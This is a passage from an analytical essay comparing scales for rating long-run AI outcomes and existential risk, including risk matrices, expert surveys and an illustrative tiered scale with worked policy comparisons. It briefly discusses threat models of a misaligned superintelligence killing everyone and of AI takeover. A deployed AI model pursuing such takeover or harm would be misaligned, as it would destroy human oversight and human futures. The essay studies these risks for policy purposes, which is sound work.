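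The world government that permanently lowers the value of civilization by 5% fits in the cell for endurable harm to all future generations, next to existential risk. The grid therefore has a place for smaller permanent losses, although they make no difference under Maxipok.

The treaty is harder to place in a column. A rater would choose "imperceptible" when thinking about the people living under it, whose lives go on as before, but "crushing" when thinking about humanity's potential, nearly all of which is gone. A single severity axis has to cover both how well people live and how much value they have lost, and these can be very different in long-run outcomes. The unamendable constitution adds another difficulty because it is comfortable for humans but crushing for digital minds.

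The grid also leaves some pairs of harms unranked. A genocide is more severe than a worldwide recession but narrower in scope, so ranking them requires deciding how to weigh scope against severity. Bostrom could leave that open because he mainly wanted to pick out one corner of the grid, but anyone who wants levels from 0 to 5 has to decide. That corner has no divisions, so it groups extinction with dystopias of little value and futures of endless torture.

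### Six colors for extinction risks

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, redrew Bostrom's grid with extra categories. The redrawn grid has rows that extend to all life on Earth and the universe, and a "hellish" column for outcomes worse than death. But they mostly set aside futures of endless suffering when they built their own scale. They also rejected "loss of potential" as unmeasurable, because humanity's potential is very hard to determine and aging might count as one of the worst losses of it.

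One proposal uses human extinction as its reference point, meaning that everybody dies and there are no future generations, not even emulations of human brains. Raters are much more likely to agree about extinction than about lost potential. But neither the treaty nor the constitution can be placed on such a scale, because humanity survives both.

The scale has six colors and is modeled on the Torino scale. Each color except purple stands for a range of probabilities that a type of disaster will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Each also corresponds to a level of effort from an earlier classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

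| Color | Probability of extinction in 100 years | Level of effort |
|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programs, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy organized around preventing extinction |

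Green, yellow and orange each span a factor of 100 in probability, because Turchin and Denkenberger think experts can usually estimate only the order of magnitude. Each color covers every disaster of one type, so the color for asteroid impacts includes asteroids nobody has discovered, whereas a Torino level applies to a single known asteroid.

They rated AI red, and nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and a large drop in world food production orange. They rated supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and global warming yellow, and asteroids green. They knew of no purple risks.

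To put smaller disasters on the same scale, Turchin and Denkenberger assume that one that kills a billion people has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction, and that a collapse of civilization has a 10% chance. These are guesses, but a reader can use them to reproduce several of the colors and to see which number to change if they disagree with one. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance that global warming kills a billion people at about 1%, so its chance of causing extinction is about 0.01%, which is yellow. They put the chance of a 10% drop in food production at about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. If each such drop killed roughly a billion people, the chance of extinction would be about 0.6%, which is orange.

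Other colors depend more on judgment. They thought a particle accelerator accident that destroyed the universe was improbable enough to be white, but they made accelerators green, partly because such an accident could also kill other civilizations.

Raters also need a clear description of the event before they can assign it a color. A reader of the online summary of the paper, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, pointed out that some kind of global warming seems likely to be a problem this century, and suggested "severe" or "runaway" climate change as a better label. Two raters could agree on how likely each amount of warming is and still choose different colors because one was thinking of 2°C and the other of 6°C.

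### Using the response to measure the risk

The probability ranges are of little use if nobody knows the probability. Turchin and Denkenberger write that for the most serious risks, such as AI, the probability is unknown but the required level of prevention is known. For these risks, the color shows how much prevention is needed instead of how likely extinction is.

Suppose a government asks why it should accept rationing and strict regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe. If experts rated AI a red risk because they thought such measures necessary, the government's adviser can't give the rating as a reason, since it only repeats the experts' recommendation. Binzel's revised Torino scale also matches levels with advice, but astronomers calculate the level from the probability and energy of an impact, so the level can be a reason to follow the advice.

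Turchin and Denkenberger defend the substitution by arguing that the right response depends little on the exact probability. Their example is an asteroid that needs nearly the same response whether its chance of hitting the Earth is 5% or 25%. That is plausible, but if the impact would cause extinction, 5% is orange on their scale and 25% is red. Their table matches orange with a Manhattan Project and red with rationing.

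A defense based on costs would be better, but it would still leave the substitution either circular or unnecessary. Suppose a program would remove a risk entirely and would cost 1% of what humanity stands to lose. The program is worth having if the probability of that loss is above 1%, so experts who are confident that the probability is between 5% and 80% can recommend the program without knowing more. But they could then publish that range and base the color on it. If they have no range, they can't know that the program is necessary, unless it would be worth having for other reasons.

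The two meanings of a color, probability and response, can also conflict. An unpreventable disaster with a 50% chance of happening would be red by its probability, but the sensible response might be to do nothing, which corresponds to white. An asteroid that was likely to hit us but easy to deflect would be red or purple by its probability, but wouldn't require anything as drastic as rationing.

For AI, they seem to have used some of each. A chart in the paper gives misaligned AI and synthetic biology the same probability, 1% to 10%, but places AI among the disasters that destroy all life on Earth and synthetic biology among those that kill only humans. A 1% to 10% chance of human extinction is orange, so AI must be red because of the greater destruction, the response it requires, or both, and an official who sees only the color can't tell which.

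The colors are still a quick way to tell a government when experts think AI deserves far more effort than asteroids, which is worth knowing. But the experts should present that judgment as advice and give their reasons separately.

### A Torino scale for AI

On the website Science 2.0, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a Torino scale for AI that uses explicit probabilities. He sorted threats into five bands of likelihood and three levels of severity, then combined the two into an index from 0 to 10.

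| Severity | Meaning | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Effects limited to a region, a closed system or a topic | 0 to 4 |
| Medium | Major disruption of society, or harm to large parts of the population or environment | From 4 for a probability below 0.01% to 8 for one of 10% to 50% |
| High | A threat to humanity's existence | 9 for a probability below 0.01%, otherwise 10 |

These rules give no index to a medium threat with a probability above 50%. They also make probability nearly irrelevant for existential threats. An index of 10 covers everything from a 0.01% chance of extinction to certainty, and a one-in-a-billion chance still gets a 9, above any medium threat. On the Torino scale itself, a remote enough chance of a global catastrophe is at level 0. Dorigo deliberately gave probability so little weight because he thinks a misaligned superintelligence must have a very high index however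 unlikely it is.

His estimates for different periods are more informative. He gives them for 10 years, 30 years and further ahead, so his estimate for a threat can rise or fall over time. For instance, he thinks handing critical systems to algorithms will become less likely to cause harm as engineers get better at checking them.

Dorigo warns that his likelihoods are totally arbitrary and his severity levels very debatable, so nobody should use the index to allocate resources. He hopes people will disagree about the numbers and so move the discussion forward. The separate estimates of likelihood and severity could help with that, but the index adds little. It may hide disagreement, because two people can both give a threat a 10 even if one thinks extinction is a thousand times as likely as the other does.

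### From Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a scale for the value of the whole future. It has seven bins, and their definitions don't involve probability. In the table, "the reachable universe" means the part of the universe we could reach before meeting the limits of space travel or the borders of an alien civilization.

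| Bin | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | A loss of more than 5%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
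| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not a Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Only one boundary, 95%, is a number. The others are comparisons with an imagined future, so raters don't have to estimate a percentage for them. People who have never read philosophy can understand "about as good as a fairly happy life today". An empty universe separates good futures from bad ones, as on Forethought's scale of achievable value.

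The two Meh bins cover the same range of value. A future of dull conscious lives and one of lifeless machinery may be equally good, or either may be better, so the seven bins have only six ordered levels. The split usefully records what kind of future it is, but numbering the bins from 1 to 7 would wrongly suggest that one Meh is always worse than the other.

Soares used the bins to forecast four scenarios: humans build a superintelligence and successfully aim it at what they would ideally want, humans build one with the wrong goals, humans somehow never build one, and aliens with their own superintelligence take over our part of the universe.

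He thinks humans with an aligned superintelligence would do best, and that most alien futures would be Pretty Good or Meh. He expects a misaligned AI would by default kill everyone and fill space with something like tiny, worthless molecular shapes, which he classes as an Unconscious Meh. He gives a Strong Dystopia less than a 0.5% chance in every scenario.

If humans never build a superintelligence, he thinks there is an 80% chance that aliens, or AI built by aliens, would eventually defeat them. The table converts his odds into percentages.

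| Bin | Humans without superintelligence | The same, if they keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | Below 0.5% | Below 0.5% |

Soares calls these numbers very rough and unstable, but he gives them because words like "likely" would be even less informative. His optimism comes from the one case in five where humans keep control, which accounts for nearly all of the 18% chance of a utopia in the middle column.

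His other remarks suggest that Weak Utopia covers a very wide range of futures. His default guess is that giving up superintelligence would make the future worse by orders of magnitude, yet he also thinks humans who give it up and keep control usually end up in a Weak Utopia. If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, the category includes futures with less than 1% of the potential value as well as futures with 94%. Moorhouse and MacAskill would call a future with 94% a eutopia and one with less than 1% nearly a total loss.

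On those numbers, the unamendable constitution would also be a Weak Utopia. It treats most digital minds badly, but it holds 40% of the achievable value, and the tier requires only 1%. People who heard that the world was heading for a "Weak Utopia" would not picture such a future. A designer who uses familiar words as labels should check that the worst outcome in each tier still fits its label.

The bins for bad futures have a similar problem. Soares points out that the gap between a fairly bad dystopia and the worst possible one is enormous, but nearly all of it falls within Weak Dystopia. That bin includes both a universe slightly worse than nothing and one where almost everybody is in agony.

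### Whose value the bins measure

Soares and Bensinger invited readers to enter their own probabilities. One reader started but gave up because he couldn't tell what "value" meant. He wondered whether to use his own values or humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares and Bensinger's institute, uses that term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The reader complained that each answer combined what will happen with what is good, leaving no room to discuss them separately.

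Bensinger replied that readers should judge by their own standards. He also predicted that extrapolating from his own values would give the same result as extrapolating from everyone's, because his values probably include taking other people's into account. If he is right, raters who disagree now would agree after enough reflection. But nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so this doesn't help two people who have to rate a future today.

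Two raters who agree on every fact about a future could still place it a tier or more apart. Soares thinks many alien civilizations may have a rich culture but no conscious experience, and that humanity might on reflection prefer such a civilization to an empty universe. A rater who agrees could call that civilization's future Pretty Good. A rater who believes only conscious experience matters would call it an Unconscious Meh, worth no more than dust.

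Asking people to use their own values is reasonable for a discussion among friends, but it would be a serious defect in an official forecast, because a change in the average rating could mean either that the outlook had changed or that different people had answered.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have used a shorter scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the largest of these surveys, from October 2023, and was published in a journal in October 2025. The 2,778 participants had all recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research.

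The surveyors told the researchers to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The question gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one.

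The median researcher gave a 10% chance to extremely good outcomes and a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, but 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Most (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. More than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. The surveyors were right to ask for a probability for each category, because an average level would have hidden this spread.

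Medians of 10% and 5% at the extremes are weak evidence against Dichotomy. They suggest that many researchers expect something in between, but the middle categories have no definitions or examples. "On balance good" could describe a future with 50% of the achievable value or one with 0.001%, as long as people are better off than they would have been without advanced AI. A believer in Dichotomy could put both in the cluster near zero.

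The question also covers only humanity. A researcher who foresaw the unamendable constitution could reasonably answer "on balance good" or even "extremely good", since people live long, comfortable lives under it.

### When the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked some of the same researchers directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9%.

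This is odd, because nearly everyone would call extinction or permanent disempowerment extremely bad, so the broader category should have received at least as high a probability. The number of options may explain some of the difference. Someone with no firm opinion might give about 20% to each of five categories but 50% to a single yes-or-no question. Whatever the cause, the mean of 9% depends partly on the scale.

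*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* contains a more extreme comparison. Before an event at Harvard, audience members chose from ranges of probability to answer nearly the same question about extinction, and the median answer was 40% to 60%. The audience had chosen to come to a discussion of AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap. But the use of ranges, a change in the wording and more than two years of AI progress could also have contributed, and nobody can separate these effects.

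Experts' estimates have changed somewhat between surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts saw about a one-in-three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 20% for extremely good outcomes, twice the later figure, and 5% for extremely bad ones. A 2019 survey of 524 researchers had medians of 20% and 2% for the same outcomes. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, although researchers in 2023 expected machines to surpass humans at every task 13 years sooner than those in 2022 had.

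The 2023 answers are now three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result can't be converted into probabilities for the five outcomes, because a researcher might want to slow down if she thinks extinction is 50% likely, or if she thinks it is 2% likely and considers that far too high.

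Forecasters can avoid vague categories by defining an event that anyone could check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. But an event that killed 50 people would almost certainly make no difference to humanity's long-run future, while the treaty might ruin that future without killing anyone.

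### Boundaries and agreement

The proposals are easiest to apply to extinction and mass death, because raters can agree on whether humanity is extinct or an event killed a billion people. For most long-run outcomes, raters would have to judge how good a future is if people survive, and they would agree on that less easily. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the definitions, since none of the proposals comes with a test in which independent raters apply it to the same outcomes.

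| Scale | What it grades | Boundaries | Tiers worse than extinction | Could two raters agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's grid | Scope and severity of a harm | Words only | None within existential risk | Often on scope, less often on severity |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's colors | Probability of extinction, or the response required | Factors of 100 for most colors | Wider destruction, such as the end of all life, but not endless suffering | If they share a probability estimate, but probably not on AI |
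| Dorigo's index | Likelihood and severity of an AI threat | Numbers for likelihood, words for severity | None | On existential threats, because nearly all score 10 |
| Soares and Bensinger's bins | Value of the whole future | 95% at the top, then comparisons with imagined futures | Two | Only if they share values |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Long-run impact on humanity | None stated, with examples only for the extremes | None | On extinction, but probably not on the middle categories |

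## Drawing up and testing a scale for long-run AI outcomes

A designer should first list who will use the scale and what they will decide with it. A minister who can pay for only one of two AI policies needs to compare how much each would improve the outcome. A regulator needs a level at which to act, and a newspaper reader only needs to know roughly how bad a forecast outcome would be. The list also limits the number of tiers. If nobody on the list would act differently on hearing "level 3" instead of "level 2", the designer can merge the two.

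Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, advise weather services to set their warning levels together with the people who receive the warnings, because the harm from a missed storm or a false alarm varies between users. For long-run AI outcomes, a missed warning can be much worse than a false alarm, because a government can't correct a permanent mistake it overlooked, while delaying an AI project unnecessarily loses some of its benefits only temporarily.

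### What the levels grade, and where probability goes

The next step is to choose the quantity to grade. The obvious candidate for comparing policies is the share of achievable value. Deaths and dollars are easier to count, but they would miss any value lost through a treaty that keeps people out of other star systems, since the treaty would cause no deaths or financial losses.

Each level should describe an outcome without reflecting how likely it is, and forecasters should give a probability for every level. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 64% of AI researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so a single level per forecast would misrepresent most researchers' views.

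They should also publish the chance of each tier *or worse*. Taggart and Wilke illustrate why with a service that warns when any category of bad weather has at least a 10% chance. Suppose one forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme weather a 9% chance each, and another gives moderate weather 11% and the others zero. Only the second forecast triggers a warning, although the first is more threatening, with a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. The anomaly disappears if the categories are "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".

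### An illustrative scale

The scale below is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.

| Tier | Share of achievable value | Anchor | Probability | This tier or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 to 1 | People reflect for a long time before making anything permanent, then use nearly all their resources very well | 30% | 100% |
| B | 0.5 to 0.9 | Groups that use space very well control 60% of it, and the rest goes to waste | 20% | 70% |
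| C | 0.1 to 0.5 | The unamendable constitution | 20% | 50% |
| D | 0.01 to 0.1 | A peaceful civilization wastes 95% of what it controls | 10% | 30% |
| E | About 0 | Human extinction | 19% | 20% |
| F | Below 0 | Suffering outweighs everything good | 1% | 1% |

The upper boundaries are those Moorhouse and MacAskill use for a "eutopia" and a "mostly great" future. The lower ones are a factor of ten apart, so that a future worth 0.05 doesn't share a tier with one worth 0.4. Each boundary needs a reason, because people will ask why a future worth 0.49 gets a worse grade than one worth 0.51.

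Raters rely mostly on the anchors, because they can compare a future with the constitution more easily than they can decide whether it is worth 0.3 or 0.6. An anchor should describe an outcome completely enough that two people imagine the same thing. Tier E could use a second anchor, since extinction isn't the only outcome with a value near zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a misaligned superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. With only extinction as an anchor, a rater might put that outcome in tier C because some humans survived.

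Outcomes worse than extinction need at least one tier of their own, so that a policy that prevents endless suffering changes the forecast.

The designer must also choose between a single scale and several columns like the IPCC's. The illustration has one column because a minister who can fund only one policy has to compare totals. Regulators' rule of rating an event by its highest level on any criterion wouldn't help the minister, because it leaves out everything good about an outcome.

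Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts the same five-level question about superintelligence. The average probability of an "extremely good" outcome ranged from 17% to 31% across the groups, and that of an "on balance good" outcome from 24% to 40%. A panel should therefore keep mostly the same members, rate at fixed dates and after events named in advance, and state whether a change in its rating comes from new evidence, new members or new definitions.

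The last choice is the companion measure, which could be the expected share of achievable value, with a range. To calculate it, the panel needs a typical value for each tier. Astronomers had a similar problem with asteroids of unknown density and reflectivity. Chesley and colleagues proposed standard values that everyone would assume unless they said otherwise, so that different groups' results would be comparable. The panel could likewise use the midpoints of its tiers as standard values. Unlike levels, values on a continuous measure can also be added, so astronomers can add up the expected energies of several possible collisions.

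### Two policies, several verdicts

Suppose the minister can afford only one of two policies. Policy 1 pays for safety work that prevents some AI takeovers, but the futures that result are mediocre. It moves 5 percentage points of probability from tier E to tier C. Policy 2 funds work to persuade governments to put expiry dates in agreements about digital minds, so that people can later correct arrangements like the constitution. It moves 10 points from C to B.

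| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of D, E or F | Falls from 30% to 25% | Stays at 30% | Policy 1 |
| Chance of C or worse | Stays at 50% | Falls from 50% to 40% | Policy 2 |
| Average rank, from A = 1 to F = 6 | Improves by 0.10 | Improves by 0.10 | Tie |
| Expected share, using midpoints | Rises by 0.015 | Rises by 0.040 | Policy 2 |
| Expected share, using the full width of each tier | Rises by 0.005 to 0.025 | Rises by 0 to 0.08 | Undecided |

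The first two rows are both binary counts. If a catastrophe is any outcome below 0.1, policy 1 is better and policy 2 achieves nothing, but raising the threshold to 0.5 reverses these results.

The ranks tie because policy 1 moves half as much probability twice as many levels. The tie would be meaningful only if every step between levels had the same value, but measured between the levels' midpoints, the step from C to B is worth 0.40 and the step from E to D only 0.055.

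Suppose futures in B are worth 0.7 and those in C are worth 0.3, the midpoints of their tiers, and futures in E are worth zero. Then policy 1 gains 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and policy 2 gains 0.10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.040. But the futures may not be in the middle of their tiers. Policy 1 gains 0.005 if the futures it saves are worth 0.1, and 0.025 if they are worth 0.5. Policy 2 gains 0.08 if it turns futures worth 0.1 into futures worth 0.9, and almost nothing if it turns futures worth 0.499 into futures worth 0.501. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the tiers alone which policy is better.

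One more piece of information often would. Let c be the average value of the C futures that either policy affects, and b the average value of the B futures that policy 2 produces. Policy 2 is better if

0.10 × (b − c) > 0.05 × c,

which is the same as b > 1.5c. Since b is at least 0.5, policy 2 must be better whenever c is below one third. If the constitution is typical, c is 0.4 and b has to be more than 0.6. The minister therefore doesn't need a more elaborate scale. She needs to ask the panel how good a typical C future is, and whether the futures policy 2 would improve are typical or just below the boundary.

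This calculation doesn't use the baseline probabilities. Two ministers who disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 40% can still agree on the comparison if they agree on how many points each policy would move.

### A lowest tier without a floor

Tier F covers every future worse than extinction, however much worse. Its average value, f, is therefore very hard to estimate and can outweigh everything else.

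If we value tiers A to E at their midpoints, they contribute about 0.49 to the expected share, and F contributes 0.01 × f. If f is −1, meaning that a typical F future is as bad as the best feasible future is good, the total is 0.48, so F barely changes it. If f is −49, F cancels out nearly all the value in the other five tiers.

Suppose a third policy moves half a percentage point from F to E. If f is −1, it gains 0.005, which is less than either of the other policies gains when scored by midpoints. If f is −8, it gains as much as policy 2. If f is −100, it gains 0.5, more than twelve times as much as policy 2.

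Very small errors in probability can then also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose a side effect of policy 2 moves a tenth of a percentage point of probability from E to F. If f is below −25, this lowers policy 2's expected value by more than 0.025 and makes it worse than policy 1. No panel could reliably detect a change that small in the probability of something that has never happened.

Splitting F at −1 would separate moderately bad futures from terrible ones, but the new bottom tier would still have no floor. Simply choosing a floor would give a tidy average but hide the most important assumption in it. A better option is to leave F out of the average, publish its probability separately, and state the value of f at which the decision would change. A minister who thinks f might be −1,000 would then know to decide almost entirely by tier F, while one who thinks it is about −1 would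 know she can mostly ignore that tier.

### What goes wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and a color or level in each cell. Companies, hospitals and governments have used them for decades, so there is more evidence about their errors than about those of any scale for the long-run future. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that people widely believe a matrix's ranking reflects an underlying numerical one.

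Louis Anthony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. If severe hazards tend to be rare, its ratings can be worse than random.

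A matrix with four cells can show how. Suppose severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high and the rest as low, and risk is severity times frequency. A hazard is rated low if both values are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that every hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 for each is then rated low and has a risk of 0.14, while one with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated medium and has a risk of 0.035. Every hazard rated medium here has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking the two groups at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

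In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for this problem in real data on 12 infections that people might catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), which made the problem more likely, but the matrix still put the real infections in the correct order. Vatanpour and colleagues had to add hypothetical infections that fitted the same pattern to get a reversal. Two of these were rated medium risk with values of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a value of 3 was rated low risk. Even without the hypothetical infections, the matrix clearly lost detail, since its low-risk category covered values from 0.003 to 3.

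They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. That seems a fair reading of their results, although 12 infections in one country are a small test.

Other errors come from doing arithmetic with the labels. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarizes a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 papers from the oil and gas industry. In 25 of them a higher score meant a worse risk, and in five a lower score did. This choice can change which risk ranks as worse. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies them. A risk with scores of 5 and 1 gets 5, and one with scores of 3 and 3 gets 9, so the second ranks as worse. If the company reverses both scales, the first risk's scores become 1 and 5, and the second's stay at 3 and 3. The products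 are still 5 and 9, but a lower product now means a worse risk, so the first ranks as worse.

Small changes to the boundaries could also rearrange the rankings. In one example in the article, the top category starts at $20 million, so a loss of that size falls in the same category as a loss of $50 billion, about what the Macondo oil spill cost BP. Thomas and colleagues found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

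Defenders mostly answer that critics are judging matrices by the wrong standard. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner replying to Cox, accepts that matrices have many limitations and that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. But he argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, gives some consistency to people's priorities and starts a robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. These are good reasons to use a matrix in a workshop, but weaker reasons to use one to divide a budget. Cox said nobody could do that effectively with a matrix's categories.

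Other defenders want to improve the design. Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or severity by a constant, because they better separate hazards of very different sizes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and proposes multiplying impact by probability, which avoids the inversions but requires numbers for both.

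The illustrative scale avoids some of these errors because it uses separate probabilities instead of a matrix, so nobody has to multiply labels. In a matrix, a 1% chance of F might score 6 for severity and 1 for likelihood, for a product of 6. A 20% chance of C might score 3 and 4, for a product of 12, so C would look twice as serious. But if f were −50, the expected loss compared with the best feasible future would be 0.51 for F and 0.14 for C. The scale's tiers are still wide, which is why the possible gains from the two policies overlap.

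### Tests to run before publishing

A designer can test a scale on invented futures before anyone uses it for a real decision. The simplest test is whether raters agree. Twenty people could independently sort thirty written descriptions into tiers, and the designer could see which descriptions and tier boundaries they disagreed about. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* reports that risk ratings in that field vary even among experts, and that some raters have differed by several orders of magnitude. Less certain raters also tended to give lower severities. If that is true of AI forecasters, a low rating may just mean that the rater was unsure, so raters should record their confidence separately.

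When raters disagree, the designer needs to know whether they pictured different futures or valued the same future differently. Better anchors can fix only the first kind of disagreement. The designer can usually tell which kind it is by asking raters what they imagined happening.

Stability is easy to check with a spreadsheet. The binary count fails, because moving its boundary from 0.1 to 0.5 changes which policy is better. Under the midpoint method, policy 2 is better whether the boundary between B and C is 0.4 or 0.6. Its gain is 0.040 in both cases, compared with 0.0125 and 0.0175 for policy 1. This check keeps the probabilities fixed, but some futures would change tier when the boundary moved, so the designer should also ask forecasters for new probabilities under the new boundaries.

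Readers also have to understand the scale, and a designer can't assume they will. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,699 people in Britain answered questions about hypothetical floods. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, not significantly better than the 7.2 average of people who had only read a short paragraph.

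In the second experiment, the researchers changed the labels. They told every participant that each level was five times as large as the one before, but some saw levels numbered 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary numbers and 10.4 with the others. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer directly from the labels. The larger numbers made people very slightly worse at reading off a level.

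This suggests printing a typical value beside each letter of the illustrative scale, such as "B (70%)" and "C (30%)". The letters alone could easily mislead, since people who remember school grades may think a C is a pass. But floods are very different from shares of the future's value, so the designer should repeat the experiment with the actual scale.

In *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one color to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. They recommend leaving color out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. An official with the same bias might choose to raise one future from 0.49 to 0.51 rather than another from 0.11 to 0.49, because only the first change crosses into a new tier.

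The most important test is whether the scale leads people to choose the worse policy. The designer can take pairs of policies, draw many possible values within each tier, and count how often the scale favours the worse policy. For policies 1 and 2, suppose b and c are each equally likely to take any value in their tiers. Policy 2 is then better in about 87% of cases, so a minister who chose by midpoints would be wrong about one time in eight, and one who chose by the chance of D to F would be wrong about seven times in eight. An error rate of one in eight may be acceptable for a small grant but not for an irreversible treaty.

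The same test should include some very unlikely F futures. If including them always changes the verdict, the scale can't support that decision without a separate judgment about tier F.

### Outcomes that nobody can rate afterwards

Forecasters improve when they find out how they did. Taggart and Wilke, for example, scored three sets of rainfall forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper against readings from 177 rain gauges in Queensland. People forecasting long-run AI outcomes are unlikely to get such feedback, because there is only one long-run future and probably nobody alive today will see how good it turns out to be.

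The best reply is to score forecasts of intermediate steps. A panel could estimate the chance that a treaty on digital minds has an expiry date by 2035, or that a single company controls most of the world's AI computing power. Taggart and Wilke's scoring rule would give panel members a reason to be honest. With a threshold of 10%, a forecaster loses 0.1 points for a false alarm and 0.9 for a missed event. Someone who believes the chance is 15% expects to lose 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 points by raising the alarm and 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 by staying silent, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

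This would show which forecasters understand treaties and AI companies, but not whether they are right that an expiry date makes the future much better. A mistake about that could go unnoticed for centuries.

### Probabilities without a background frequency

AI takeovers have no background frequency like the one behind the Palermo scale. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that where historical data are scarce or missing, assessors should estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than give precise probabilities. A panel that can't decide between 10% and 20% could still agree on whether the probability is "1% to 10%" or "above 10%".

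Broad bands avoid false precision, but they don't make the probabilities any better known, and two experts can still be three bands apart. The stronger reply is that choosing between policies depends on how much each one changes the probabilities, not on where they start, as the comparison of policies 1 and 2 showed. Those changes are also hard to estimate, but there is sometimes evidence about them, such as tests of whether a safety method works on current AI systems. The starting probabilities matter more for deciding how much to spend on AI policy overall.

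### Disagreement about value

Raters' values can reverse the choice between the two policies. Suppose a rater thinks that value levels off once a civilization is large and happy. If nobody suffers much in the futures the two policies would affect, she might value a typical C future at 0.95 and a typical B future at 0.98. Policy 1 then gains 0.0475 and policy 2 only 0.003, so policy 1 is about sixteen times as good. With the midpoint values, policy 2 was nearly three times as good as policy 1.

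Describing outcomes separately from valuing them would be better than averaging panel members' values. The panel would forecast outcomes defined by who holds power and what people can still undo, and each user would then apply her own values. An average would depend on who was on the panel and might match nobody's view.

| Who holds power | People can still undo it | Effectively permanent |
|---|---|---|
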